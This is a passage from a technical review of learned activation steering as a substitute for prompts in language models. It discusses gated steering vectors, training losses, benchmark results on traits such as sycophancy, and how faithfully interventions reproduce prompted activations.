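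This is good evidence that the effects of examples and steering add up on the log-odds scale, within a certain range. It is weaker evidence for the Bayesian explanation, since a curve with four adjustable constants can describe many kinds of gradual switch. The formula also fails under strong steering, where the answers drift towards chance even after many examples. In one model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

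Bigelow and colleagues also computed steering vectors from prompts that already contained several examples. When the vectors were scaled to equal length, these had a weaker effect than a vector computed from a single question. They call this result counter-intuitive and do not explain it. In this account, a match means only that the probability of "Yes" is the same. Two interventions that match in this sense could still produce different activations and lead to different replies if the model went on writing.

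### From one head to a whole reply

None of these results shows that one small intervention can match a prompt throughout a model and over a long reply. Zhu and Zhu point out that steering at an early layer changes the queries and context activations at later layers, which their theorem holds fixed. One could look for a new shift at every layer, but they don't claim this would match the full model. Bigelow and colleagues test the full model, but only on short answers with a few possible labels, and they average the results over many questions.

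Dherin and colleagues' equivalence covers every layer, but it needs a new weight change and a new bias for every token at every layer. A 200-token reply from a 32-layer model would need 6,400 of each. A rank-one intervention at every layer of that model has only 32 directions, and the algebra does not imply that 6,400 separate vectors would lie on or near 32 lines.

None of the theorems cover how errors build up over a long reply, because they compare activations on the same text. If a small error leads the steered model to choose a different tenth word, all its later activations depend on text that the prompted model didn't write. The intervention then has to produce the right shift for this new text, and further errors can take the reply further from the prompted model's. How large the errors become depends on the prompt, the model and the form of the intervention, and the only way to find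 out is to train an intervention and measure them.

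## The form of the intervention: one vector, with a strength for each token

Heyman and Vandeputte start with the simplest replacement for a prompt, constant steering. They work out which assumptions about the prompt's shifts must hold for constant steering to reproduce them, then relax the one that their measurements clearly contradict. A large neural network could probably learn to copy the shifts closely, but it would be no easier to understand than the model it steers.

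### From a prompt to a vector

Take one layer and write $\Delta_i$ for the accumulated shift at response token $i$. The single-direction assumption is that all these shifts lie along one line:

$$\Delta_i=c_i\,z$$

Here $z$ is a fixed vector for the trait at that layer, and $c_i$ is a number that may depend on the whole prompt and the response so far. Heyman and Vandeputte argue that this form is plausible because earlier work brought out many traits by adding directions to activations, and the model may use the same directions when it follows an instruction. But even if there is a direction for flattery, an instruction to flatter may also change other things, such as the length of the reply. The assumption seems to fail entirely for some formatting instructions.

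The equal-size assumption is that $\lVert\Delta_i\rVert$ is the same at every token. Together, the two assumptions give constant steering, provided the shifts also point the same way along the line, since $2z$ and $-2z$ have equal length. The measured shifts are not equal in size, because the prompt changes the activations at some tokens a lot and at others hardly at all.

Heyman and Vandeputte therefore replace equal size with what one could call readable size. They assume that the size of the shift is a function of the token's own activation before steering:

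$$\lVert\Delta_i\rVert=f(A_i;\theta)$$

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side. Training fits the parameters $\theta$ separately for each trait, so they must encode whatever matters about the instruction.

The attention formula gives some support for this. Token $i$'s attention score on a prompt token $p$ is $q_i^\top k_p/\sqrt d$, and the query is $q_i=W_QA_i$, where $W_Q$ is the matrix that turns an activation into a query. Leaving out normalization and positional encoding, the score equals

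$$\Big(\frac{W_Q^\top k_p}{\sqrt d}\Big)\cdot A_i$$

which is the dot product of the token's activation with a vector that stays the same throughout the reply. A small function could learn such a vector. However, the prompt's share of attention also depends on how well the query matches all the other tokens, and $f$ has no direct access to their keys. The activation may contain some of this information, since earlier layers have already mixed in parts of the preceding text, but nothing guarantees that it contains enough.

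### The gate

Heyman and Vandeputte choose about the simplest function that can be zero at some tokens and large at others. Their Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) changes each activation to

$$A_i'=A_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot A_i+b)\,z$$

The vector $w$ has as many entries as the activation, and the dot product $w\cdot A_i$ measures how strongly the activation contains the feature that $w$ picks out. The number $b$ sets a threshold. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the gate's output is zero at tokens where the feature is too weak. Where the feature is strong enough, the gate's output multiplies the steering vector $z$. Training fits $w$, $b$ and $z$ together.

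The remaining symbol, $\alpha$, is a global strength. During training, it equals a judge's score for how strongly the example response shows the trait, so the gate only has to learn where to steer. After training, the user can set it. Doubling $\alpha$ at a single layer doubles every change to the activations on a given text without altering which tokens the gate selects.

An activation in Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 entries. PSR therefore needs 3,072 numbers for $w$, 3,072 for $z$ and one for $b$, or 6,145 per layer. Over all 28 layers, that is 172,060 numbers, about 0.005% of the model's 3.2 billion parameters. Constant steering needs 3,072 numbers per layer and 86,016 in total.

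Since the gate never outputs a negative number, PSR also requires all the shifts to point the same way along $z$. It could not reproduce the effect of an instruction that strengthened a feature at some tokens and weakened it at others, even if all the instruction's shifts lay on one line.

### A worked example

Suppose a reply has four tokens, and the prompt shifts them by 4, 0, 0 and 2 along $z$. The constant with the smallest squared error is their average, 1.5. Its errors are 2.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and their squares add up to 11. The squares of the shifts add up to 20, so the relative error over the whole reply is $\sqrt{11/20}\approx0.74$. A perfect copy would have a relative error of 0, and leaving the activations alone would give 1.

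Now suppose the activations contain a feature with the values 5, 1, 0 and 3 at the four tokens. The gate $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{feature}-1)$ outputs 4, 0, 0 and 2, so the copy is exact. Without the ReLU, the third token would get a strength of −1, which would push its activations away from the trait.

The gate depends on a feature that separates tokens needing different strengths. If the third token's value were 5 instead of 0, it would equal the first token's, although the prompt shifts one of them by 4 and the other not at all. Any function of this feature would then give both tokens the same strength. The best shared strength is 2, which leaves a relative error of at least $\sqrt{8/20}\approx0.63$. A real gate can combine all 3,072 entries of the activation, so it may be able to use another feature that separates the two tokens.

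If the single-direction assumption fails, the error is harder to repair. For example, we can take the original feature values and add a fifth token, which the prompt shifts by 2 at right angles to $z$. If the gate outputs zero for this token, the intervention is still exact on the first four, but the squared error is 4 out of a total of 24, which gives a relative error of $\sqrt{4/24}\approx0.41$. No other single direction does better, whatever the strengths, and the best constant vector leaves a relative error of 0.82. A second vector with its own gate could remove the error, and Heyman and Vandeputte suggest interventions with several directions as future work.

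### One layer or all of them

Heyman and Vandeputte test PSR at a single layer, where it has to copy the shift accumulated up to that layer, and at every layer, where each intervention copies only the shift added at its own layer. Even a perfect copy at a single layer stops matching the prompted model if that model's later layers take anything more from the instruction.

When every layer has an intervention, the gates read activations that interventions at earlier layers have already changed. Errors at one layer can therefore affect later layers, and Heyman and Vandeputte think it unlikely that their assumptions hold well at every layer. They train the interventions at all layers together partly to limit this problem.

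The two variants also differ in how earlier steering can affect the gate's input. In the single-layer form, the layers below the steered one run normally, so earlier steering can affect the gate's input only by changing the words the model wrote. In the all-layer form, it can also affect that input through attention to earlier tokens whose activations the intervention has changed.

To compare the variants, Heyman and Vandeputte steered the three models whose shifts they had measured towards the same three traits. They adjusted each method's global strength until its responses were as coherent as prompted ones, and had a judge model score how strongly the responses showed the trait. These are the average scores with activation matching as the training objective:

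| Model | Constant, one layer | Gated, one layer | Constant, all layers | Gated, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.4 | 66.8 | 95.8 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1 | 74.7 | 91.3 | 96.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.8 | 60.9 | 83.6 | 83.9 |

The gate helps considerably at one layer. But adding constant vectors at all the other layers helps much more, and with those vectors added, the gate makes little difference. So for personality traits, the choice of layers matters more than the choice of tokens. Steering the question's tokens as well as the response's also made no substantial difference.

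The gate matters far more for formatting instructions, such as writing without commas. With interventions at all layers and activation matching again, the four models tested followed between 13% and 37% of the instructions under constant steering, and between 49% and 71% with gates. This is probably because a model can be flattering throughout a reply, whereas many formatting rules concern particular places in it. On AxBench, a benchmark of 500 varied concepts per model, adding gates raised the score from 0.783 to 0.871 for Gemma-2-2B and from 1.053 to 1.120 for Gemma-2-9B, on a scale from 0 to 2.

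### Other rules for choosing tokens

These comparisons show that a learned gate often beats a constant, but many other rules would also treat tokens differently. An older one raises every token to the same level of the trait. Heyman and Vandeputte describe a method of this kind by Stolfo and colleagues (2025), which takes the average projection $t$ onto the steering vector in examples that show the trait and sets every token's projection to that value. If $z$ has length 1, the strength at token $i$ is

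$$t-z\cdot A_i$$

In fixed projection, the strength is also a function of the token's own activation. It is the PSR gate without the ReLU, with $w=-z$ and $b=t$. The two methods differ in which feature of the activation sets the strength. Fixed projection pushes hardest where the trait is weakest, while PSR learns from examples where to push.

A prompt does not necessarily push hardest where the trait is weakest. In the four-token example, suppose the projections are 1, 3, 0 and 2 without the prompt and 5, 3, 0 and 4 with it. The projections with the prompt average 3. Setting every projection to 3 shifts the original values by 2, 0, 3 and 1, so the largest shift is on the third token, which the prompt did not change. The relative error is $\sqrt{14/20}\approx0.84$, which is worse than that of the best constant shift.

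On formatting instructions, Stolfo and colleagues' method achieved 29.0%, 39.1%, 19.8% and 30.8% on the four models. Single-layer PSR, applied at the layers that had worked best for Stolfo and colleagues, achieved 62.8%, 54.9%, 62.7% and 66.1%. But this version of PSR was trained on the prompted responses, whereas Stolfo and colleagues' vector is an untrained difference in means. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained PSR to match the prompted activations instead, it achieved 29.3%, 39.0%, 22.3% and 47.5%, clearly beating Stolfo and colleagues' method only on the fourth model. Much of PSR's advantage may therefore come from the training rather than from choosing tokens more accurately.

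The rule that uses the least information is to choose tokens at random. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) added a fixed vector at each token with probability $p$. Their vector came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. They summed the ten directions most characteristic of texts with the trait. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. For inducing fear or sadness, steering 70% of the tokens achieved over 75% of the full effect. On Gemma 2 2B, where they measured fluency, the text became less fluent and more repetitive as they steered more tokens.

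In a second paper, *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing which tokens to steer, keeping the vector, its strength and the fraction of steered tokens the same. This separates the effect of which tokens are steered from the effect of how many. One of their rules steers a token if its projection onto the desired direction falls below a threshold. This rule follows the same idea as fixed projection, except that it adds either the full vector or nothing.

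Their other rule also takes the recent past into account. Let $s_i$ be the token's projection, measured in standard deviations above its usual value. The shortfall $e_i$ is how far $s_i$ lies below a target of 0.75, and $\bar e_i$ is a running average of the shortfall over roughly the last five tokens. The probability of steering the token is

$$p_i=p_0+e_i+0.2\,\bar e_i,\qquad \bar e_i=0.8\,\bar e_{i-1}+0.2\,e_i$$

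cut off at 0 and 1, with $p_0$ chosen to give the desired fraction of steered tokens. With these numbers, the memory term strengthens the response to a lasting shortfall by 20%. If the shortfall changes sign at every token, it adds only about 2%.

When only a few tokens were steered, both rules changed behaviour two to three times as much as random selection. The difference shrank as the fraction grew, because the rules and random selection then chose mostly the same tokens. The rules still preserved fluency better at larger fractions. With 80% of the tokens steered away from toxicity on Gemma 2 2B, random selection raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, from 23.0 to 39.9. The threshold rule raised it to 27.8, and the rule with memory to 26.5.

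A further test on Gemma separated the contributions of the current token and the recent past. With half of the tokens steered, toxicity fell by 0.12 when the tokens were selected at random, 0.15 when they were selected using only the running average, 0.21 using only the current token's projection, and 0.24 using both. Most of the useful information was therefore in the current token's activation, as the readable-size assumption requires. The extra 0.03 from adding the running average is less certain, because each of the two figures varies by about 0.02 between runs. A learned gate might also have less need for an explicit memory, because it can learn its own feature and a token's activation already contains traces of the preceding text.

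Eshraghi and colleagues also tried steering where the model is uncertain about the next word, which seems similar to steering at Heyman and Vandeputte's branching points. This did much worse than their own two rules when few tokens could be steered. But it is a poor test of the branching-point idea. The uncertainty can be measured only after a full run of the model, so their rule acted one token late, after the model had already picked the word. A model can also be uncertain between two words that have nothing to do with the trait.

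### Following the prompt's attention

One could also take the strengths from the model's attention instead of learning a gate. One such method, which Zhu and Zhu cite alongside PSR, is *Prompt-Activation Duality* by Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026). It steers at the level of attention and follows the contributions a prompt makes there. For one head at token $i$, that contribution is the shift $m_i(p_i-o_i)$ from the attention identity, where $m_i$ is the prompt's share of attention.

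In principle, working with this quantity avoids the main weakness of the readable-size assumption, because $m_i$ already accounts for the competing tokens. It also allows the direction to change from token to token. However, the description is less compact. Llama-3.2-3B has 24 heads in each of its 28 layers, so there are 672 such contributions at every token, compared with 28 strengths for PSR. Calculating these contributions exactly also requires the prompt's keys and values, so a method that runs without the prompt has to approximate them.

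### Imitating the prompt or intervening less

PSR may beat constant steering at one layer partly because it leaves many tokens unsteered. Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods at equal coherence, so a method that disturbs the text less can use a higher global strength and show more of the trait. This explanation is a serious possibility because Eshraghi and colleagues chose which tokens to steer by coin flip, without using information about any prompt, and still kept most of the effect.

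But some of Heyman and Vandeputte's results are hard to explain this way. Constant steering at all layers changes every token once per layer, yet on personality traits it did about as well as gated steering. The gain from gating at one layer also depended on the training objective. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding a gate raised the trait score from 50.1 to 74.7 when the objective was to match the prompted activations. When the objective was to make the prompted responses likely, a gate raised the score only from 44.0 to 45.0, although it could leave tokens unchanged just as well.

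For formatting instructions, single-layer gates did much better on all four models when they were trained on the responses than when they were trained to imitate the activations. But in two sycophantic replies from Llama-3.2-3B, Heyman and Vandeputte found that a gate trained only on responses still acted strongly at much the same tokens as the prompt. They judged the agreement by eye and give no figure for it. If it holds more widely, acting strongly at those tokens is useful in itself and not just a by-product of how attention works.

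A direct test would replace the gate's output at each token with a strength drawn at random from the values the trained gate usually produces. This would keep the amount of steering about the same and change only its placement. Heyman and Vandeputte did not run this control. *Right Token, Right Time* comes closest, showing that placement matters even when the number of steered tokens is fixed. But the rules that worked there steer wherever the trait is weak, and Eshraghi and colleagues did not compare the chosen tokens with those that a prompt would have shifted.

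## Training objectives: matching activations or matching responses

An intervention's formula limits what it can copy, but its training determines how much of that it does copy. A gate on Llama-3.1-8B helped a great deal with one training objective and hardly at all with another. The two objectives used the same training examples but different losses, the loss being the quantity that training minimizes.

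### Making the training examples

Each example starts from two versions of an input, $x$ and $x'$, that differ only in the trait. For personality traits, Heyman and Vandeputte follow the procedure of Chen and colleagues' persona-vectors benchmark. It has 20 training questions per trait and five instructions that ask for the trait, so placing each instruction before each question gives 100 pairs. The model answers each prompt with an instruction ten times, using random sampling to vary the answers, which gives 1,000 responses. Five instructions for the opposite behaviour give another 1,000. The benchmark keeps a separate set of 20 questions for evaluation.

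Some of these responses fail because the model ignores the instruction or rambles, so two judge models score each response from 0 to 1, one for the trait and one for coherence. Heyman and Vandeputte discard every response with a coherence score below 0.5. They also discard responses to trait-eliciting instructions if the trait score is below 0.5. A wrong answer can still get a coherence score of 1 if it makes sense. For the hallucinating trait, the two scores partly conflict, because the description of a perfect coherence score also excludes hallucinations.

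Because of the filter, the student trains only on responses in which the prompt worked. If an instruction brings out the trait in 700 of 1,000 responses, for example, the student trains on those 700, all of which show the trait. A student that learned to write like its training examples would show the trait more reliably than the prompted model does. Heyman and Vandeputte mention this as one way a replacement might surpass the prompt.

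That argument works for training on responses but less well for training on activations. Discarding the failures doesn't change the targets at the remaining tokens, which are the prompted model's activations. A student that matched them perfectly would choose its next word with the prompted model's probabilities, and so would fail as often. The student never sees the instruction, so it has to learn one average effect for all five. Filtering could still help indirectly by weighting that average toward the instructions that work best, since they contribute the most surviving responses.

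During training, the trait judge's score is the global strength $\alpha$, so the intervention acts at 0.6 of its full strength on a flattering reply that scores 0.6. After filtering, the positive examples all score between 0.5 and 1. Setting $\alpha$ above 1 after training is therefore an extrapolation, and Heyman and Vandeputte searched values from 0 to 10.

They found that positive examples were enough. To include negative examples as well, they recommend adding a learned offset to the score, initialized at −0.5. A neutral reply with a score of 0.1 then starts with an intervention strength of −0.4, which pushes away from the trait.

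The procedure differs somewhat for the other benchmarks. For formatting instructions, a script that checks the format replaces the trait judge, and the coherence filter doesn't apply if it would leave fewer than 20 examples. AxBench supplies 72 training examples per concept. A different, stronger model wrote their steered responses, so the student doesn't learn from its own prompted text.

### What each loss rewards

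Difference in means requires no training, but it is also the solution to a fitting problem. Give each recorded activation $A_n$ a label $t_n$, which is 1 if the text shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The difference in means is the vector $z$ that minimises

$$\sum_n\lVert A_n-\mu-t_n z\rVert^2$$

where $\mu$ is a second fitted vector that ends up as the average activation without the trait. So $z$ is the best single vector for predicting an activation from the label. Nothing in this calculation depends on what happens when someone adds $z$ to the activations of a running model.

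Activation matching does take that into account. Write $A_{k,i}(x'y')$ for the prompted activation of response token $i$ at layer $k$, and $\hat A_{k,i}(xy')$ for the activation of the same token when the model runs without the instruction but with the intervention. For an intervention at layer $l$ of a model with $N$ layers, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

$$L_{\text{match}}=\sum_{k=l}^{N}\sum_i\big\lVert \hat A_{k,i}(xy')-A_{k,i}(x'y')\big\rVert^2$$

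If the sum stopped at layer $l$ and every example had the same strength, the best constant vector would be the average shift there. Because the sum continues to the last layer, training may produce a worse match at layer $l$ if that improves the match at later layers. The later layers probably contribute most of the sum, since the shifts are larger there. When every layer has an intervention, the sum starts at the first layer, which should keep an intervention that fits its own layer badly from worsening the match at later layers.

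Response likelihood ignores the activations and rewards only the words. With $\hat p$ for the steered model's probabilities, the loss is

$$L_{\text{resp}}=-\sum_i\log\hat p\,(y'_i\mid x,\,y'_{<i})$$

Here $y'_{<i}$ denotes the response tokens before token $i$. Two interventions that give the response tokens the same probabilities have the same loss, even if their activations are very different. Computing the loss doesn't require running the model with the prompt, so the responses can come from any source, including another model or a person.

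Between these two lies matching the full next-token distribution, as in context distillation:

$$L_{\text{dist}}=\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x',y'_{<i})\,\big\|\,\hat p(\cdot\mid x,y'_{<i})\big)$$

Suppose the text so far is "Your plan is", and the prompted model would continue with "brilliant" 50% of the time, "wonderful" 30% and "sound" 20%. This loss uses all three probabilities, while response likelihood uses only the word the model picked. On average over many unfiltered responses from the prompted model, the two losses differ only by a constant, so the same intervention minimizes both. This equivalence no longer holds if the responses are filtered or come from another writer.

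Heyman and Vandeputte did not test this loss. *SteerDistill* (2026) uses it for language-model agents but trains the model's weights rather than an intervention on its activations. It also filters the turns, so that the student learns from the prompted model only where the steering prompt led to an accepted response.

All the losses so far reward resemblance to a target. Preference training uses a contrast instead, between a steered response $y^c$ and an ordinary response $y$ to the same question. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced a version called Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). With the intervention switched on, training tries to increase

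$$\Delta^+=\frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log\hat p(y^c\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y|}\log\hat p(y\mid x)$$

by minimising $-\log\sigma(\Delta^+)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $|y|$ the number of tokens in $y$. The steered response should become more probable and the ordinary one less so. The factor $\beta$ is the amount by which the log-probability of $y^c$ falls short of that of $y$ in the unsteered model, or 1 if that is larger. If the two log-probabilities are −45 and −40, $\beta$ is 5. Responses that the model would hardly ever write on its own therefore get more weight.

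RePS has a second term that trains the same steering vector for suppressing the concept as well as for bringing it out. In this term, the intervention removes any positive component along the vector from each activation, and the goal is to make the ordinary response the more probable one.

An earlier preference method, BiPO, measured the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses relative to the unsteered model's. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes steering less effective. An unsteered model is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge when answering a programming question, so a loss that keeps the steered model close to the unsteered one discourages such answers.

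Training also requires choosing a coefficient. Wu and colleagues draw it at random from a set of positive values for each example, and report that this makes training more stable. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, train the coefficient together with the vector, because choosing it afterwards can take hundreds of sampled responses for every new vector. According to their analysis, if activations have $n$ entries, the coefficient's learning rate should be proportional to $\sqrt n$ and the vector's to $1/\sqrt n$. In Heyman and Vandeputte's method, the judge supplies the coefficient during training, but they still have to search for a good value afterwards.

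### Keeping the gate from getting stuck at zero

A ReLU gate can fail in a way that a constant cannot. Its output is zero whenever $w\cdot A_i+b$ is negative, and small changes to $w$ and $b$ then leave the output at zero. If this happens at every token of every training response, no small change reduces the loss, and the gate stays off for good. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore add a penalty for each response,

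$$L_{\text{gate}}=\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_i g_i\Big)$$

where $g_i$ is the gate's output at token $i$. If a four-token response has outputs of 0.3, 0, 0 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.6. Once the sum reaches 1, the penalty is zero and no longer affects training.

A single token can satisfy this mild requirement, and meeting it doesn't make the intervention strong, because training can double the gate's output and halve the vector without changing their product. The penalty depends on $w$ and $b$ only through the same ReLU, so it can't turn a gate back on once it is off everywhere. It can only raise outputs that are still positive.

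Heyman and Vandeputte left out the penalty on AxBench because it lowered the scores in their tuning experiments, especially with activation matching. They don't explain why it had this effect.

### Earlier imitation of in-context examples

Before PSR, two methods trained vectors to imitate a prompt made of solved examples, both for models that take images as well as text. *LIVE* (Peng, Hao and colleagues, 2024) added one vector per layer to Idefics, a nine-billion-parameter model, and learned a single strength for each vector. For every training question, it recorded the model's next-token distribution with 32 randomly chosen solved examples in the prompt, then trained the vectors so that the model produced the same distribution without the examples. Since the examples changed each time, the vectors had to capture what they had in common. A second loss rewarded the correct answer.

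Peng and colleagues also tried each loss alone. On VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about images, the model answered 29.25% correctly without examples and 56.18% with 32 of them. Vectors trained only to match the prompted model's output distribution reached 54.76%, which is 95% of the prompt's gain. Vectors trained only on correct answers reached 41.64%. Vectors trained with both losses reached 58.54%, surpassing the prompt only because the correct answers added information that the prompted model didn't supply. The order was the same on a second benchmark, OK-VQA.

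Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks*, matched the activations at every layer instead, again with an added loss for correct answers. Their method, MimIC, has one vector for each attention head and sets its strength from the attention identity. Before normalization, let $Z_1$ be a token's total attention weight on the examples and $Z_2$ its total weight on everything else. The examples' share is then

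$$m=\frac{Z_1}{Z_1+Z_2}$$

The model can compute $Z_2$ without the examples, so MimIC only has to learn $Z_1$, and it estimates $\log Z_1$ as a linear function of the query. Unlike PSR's gate, MimIC therefore accounts exactly for the competing tokens, at least within one head.

With 1,000 training questions, MimIC scored 59.64% on VQAv2 and LIVE scored 53.71%. MimIC still scored 57.95% when Jiang and colleagues gave each head a fixed strength, so most of its advantage over LIVE must come from something other than varying the strength, such as having a vector for each head or matching activations. They also tried replacing a head's vector with a linear function of the query, so that its direction could vary. This lowered the score from 58.84% to 47.68%, perhaps because the more flexible function also learned the peculiarities of the randomly chosen examples.

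Jiang and colleagues then measured how far each model's activations at the first token of the answer were from those produced with 32 examples in the prompt. On VQAv2, the average distance was 42.97 for the unmodified model, 32.13 for MimIC trained to match the output distribution, and 30.17 for MimIC trained to match activations. About 70% of the original distance remained after activation matching, even though the model answered more questions correctly than with the prompt.

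Training on correct answers alone can even move a model's activations further from the prompted ones. Jiang and colleagues trained the same model with LoRA, which learns small low-rank changes to the weights. It scored 55.60%, nearly as high as with the prompt, but the distance between its activations and the prompted ones rose to 61.18. With activation matching added, the distance was 31.89.

The choice of target doesn't always matter so much. *Token Distillation* (2025) addresses a related problem, learning input vectors for new tokens, and reports no significant difference in benchmark scores between matching activations and matching outputs. It favors matching activations because training can stop at an earlier layer, which makes it faster.

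### Which objective steers better

Heyman and Vandeputte trained the same forms of intervention with different losses, so their results allow a direct comparison of the losses. The table gives trait scores out of 100 for Llama-3.1-8B, at the same coherence as prompting, and AxBench scores out of 2 for two sizes of Gemma-2. Each intervention acts at a single layer.

| Objective | Traits, constant | Traits, gated | AxBench 2B, constant | AxBench 2B, gated | AxBench 9B, constant | AxBench 9B, gated |
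|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 30.2 | – | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| Response likelihood | 44.0 | 45.0 | 0.504 | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.667 |
| Activation matching | 50.1 | 74.7 | 0.311 | 0.367 | 0.903 | 0.900 |

For personality traits, trained interventions score higher than the difference-in-means vector, and those trained to match activations score highest. The difference-in-means vector acted only on the response's tokens, while the trained interventions also acted on the question's, but this explains little of the gap. When Heyman and Vandeputte applied the trained constant vectors only to the response, the vectors still scored 42.9 with response likelihood and 51.1 with activation matching.

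Activation matching scored higher than response likelihood in 10 of 12 comparisons, which covered all three models, constant and gated steering, and one layer or all layers. The exceptions were constant steering at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 48.8 against 51.8, and gated steering at all layers of Llama-3.2-3B, where it scored 92.5 against 94.4.

However, the size of activation matching's advantage depends on the required coherence. When Heyman and Vandeputte let the coherence of Llama-3.1-8B fall to 80 out of 100, constant steering scored 88.4 with response likelihood and 89.0 with activation matching, and gated steering scored 96.8 and 98.8. Both objectives therefore found interventions that can bring out the trait strongly, but those trained on responses reduced coherence more in doing so.

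A likely reason is that activation matching has more information in its targets. With an intervention at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, it compares 4,096 numbers at each of 17 layers, or 69,632 numbers for every token of the response. Response likelihood has only one target token at each position, and many of those tokens would have been probable without steering. Training on likelihood also lets the intervention change the activations in other ways, as long as the training responses remain probable, and some of these changes may do harm when the model writes its own text.

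On AxBench, the order reverses for the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. Gated steering scored 0.618 when trained on response likelihood and 0.367 when trained to match activations. The difference comes from the judge's score for expressing the concept, which was 0.433 out of 2 with activation matching and 0.794 with response likelihood. Coherence was about equal, and answers were more relevant to the question with activation matching. A gate stuck at zero can't be the main cause, since constant steering has no gate and shows the same reversal.

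One possible explanation is that the responses came from a stronger outside model, which Wu and colleagues identify as GPT-4o-mini. Training on response likelihood teaches the student to write what GPT-4o-mini wrote, while activation matching teaches it to reproduce Gemma-2-2B's activations on that text when the steering prompt comes first. If the prompt has only a weak effect on Gemma-2-2B, a good copy of those activations will also have a weak effect, however well GPT-4o-mini expressed the concept. The prompt does seem to have a weaker effect on Gemma-2-2B, where its concept score was 0.719, than on Gemma-2-9B, where it was 1.055.

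Other results from the same benchmark suggest that this explanation is at least incomplete. The responses for Gemma-2-9B also came from an outside model, yet activation matching scored 0.900 there, against 0.667 for gated steering. On Gemma-2-2B, with the same writer and prompt as before, activation matching also scored higher when the gated intervention acted at all layers (0.871 against 0.690). The depth of the intervention could matter too. The concepts in both subsets come from layer 20, which is presumably also where the single-layer interventions act. That layer is close to the top of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers but near the middle of Gemma-2-9B's 42.

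Heyman and Vandeputte don't explain the reversal. They also didn't retrain the interventions on responses that Gemma-2-2B generated itself, which would have isolated the effect of using an outside writer's responses. The same reversal occurs with single-layer gates on formatting instructions, where the models generated their own training responses.

RePS trains on the same kind of outside responses. A single constant vector trained with it scored 0.606 on Gemma-2-2B, higher than with either of Heyman and Vandeputte's trained objectives, and 0.892 on Gemma-2-9B, about the same as with activation matching. The preference loss may not fully explain these scores, because Wu and colleagues also varied the coefficient during training and gave the student an ordinary response to contrast with each steered one.

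## Faithfulness to the prompt, and what the intervention reveals

Heyman and Vandeputte measured how closely an intervention trained by activation matching copies the prompted activations, which trait scores don't measure. They took the model's prompted responses to questions held out of training and ran the model over each one with the intervention in place of the prompt. For each activation, they then compared how far the intervention and the prompt had moved it from its unsteered value.

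Let $\hat\Delta_{l,i}$ be the total change that the intervention has caused in response token $i$ by layer $l$, and $\Delta_{l,i}$ the prompt's accumulated shift there. The relative error is

$$e_{l,i}=\frac{\lVert\hat\Delta_{l,i}-\Delta_{l,i}\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_{l,i}\rVert}$$

A perfect copy has an error of 0, and no steering has an error of 1. An error above 1 therefore means the activation is further from the prompted one than it would be without steering. This can happen even if the direction is right, since a change 2.5 times the correct length has an error of 1.5.

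Faithfulness is a matter of degree, because the error probably can't be exactly 0. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves under mild assumptions that steering with a constant vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce.

To judge which errors count as small, Heyman and Vandeputte also measured the error between prompts that a user would treat as equivalent. The persona benchmark has five such instructions for each trait, and the size of the difference between the activations they produce serves as a reference value.

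### How close the interventions come

For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, gated steering at all layers, trained by activation matching, came closest to the prompt. From layer 10 of 28 onwards, its error was clearly below the reference value, so by this measure it matched the instruction to flatter more closely than a reworded instruction did.

Averaging explains part of this result, which Heyman and Vandeputte call surprising. The intervention learns roughly the average effect of all five instructions. For any five vectors, the root-mean-square distance from a vector to the average is $\sqrt{2/5}\approx0.63$ times the root-mean-square distance between two of them. A perfect copy of the average shift would therefore beat the reference by more than a third. The result is still good evidence that one direction and one gate per layer can capture what the five instructions have in common, but not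 that they can capture what is specific to any one wording.

Constant steering at all layers also had a low error when trained by activation matching, even though the prompt's shifts vary from token to token and a constant vector does not. This is possible because the error is measured on the accumulated change, which includes how each layer responds to the vectors added at earlier layers, and that response can differ between tokens. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model redistributes the effect to the appropriate tokens in later layers.

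Single-layer interventions had errors above 1 at the layer where they acted and below 1 in later layers. Heyman and Vandeputte interpret this as partial recovery, with later layers bringing unusual activations back towards the model's normal behaviour. They also mapped how strongly a constant vector trained on response likelihood changed the activations. The strength was uniform at layer 16, where they added the vector, but by layer 26 it had begun to resemble the prompt's pattern of strong and weak shifts. They based this observation on only two replies, which they compared by eye.

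The error could also fall without any redistribution. Suppose the prompt shifts a token by 4 at layer 16 and by 12 at layer 26, in the same direction. An intervention that adds 10 at layer 16 has a relative error of 1.5 at that layer, but only 0.17 at layer 26 if the layers between pass it on unchanged. Activation matching encourages this kind of overshoot because its loss includes all the later layers. But overshoot can't explain why a uniform change becomes uneven, so some redistribution probably occurs.

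The method of averaging may also exaggerate the errors above 1. Suppose the prompt shifts one token by 2 and another by 0.1, and a constant vector shifts both by 1.05. The relative errors are 0.475 and 9.5, which average about 5. But dividing the sum of the squared errors by the sum of the squared shifts, then taking the square root, gives a relative error of 0.67, which is better than the 1 that no steering would give. The published formula applies to one token at a time. If Heyman and Vandeputte averaged its ratios across tokens, a few tokens that the prompt hardly affects could push a method's error above 1.

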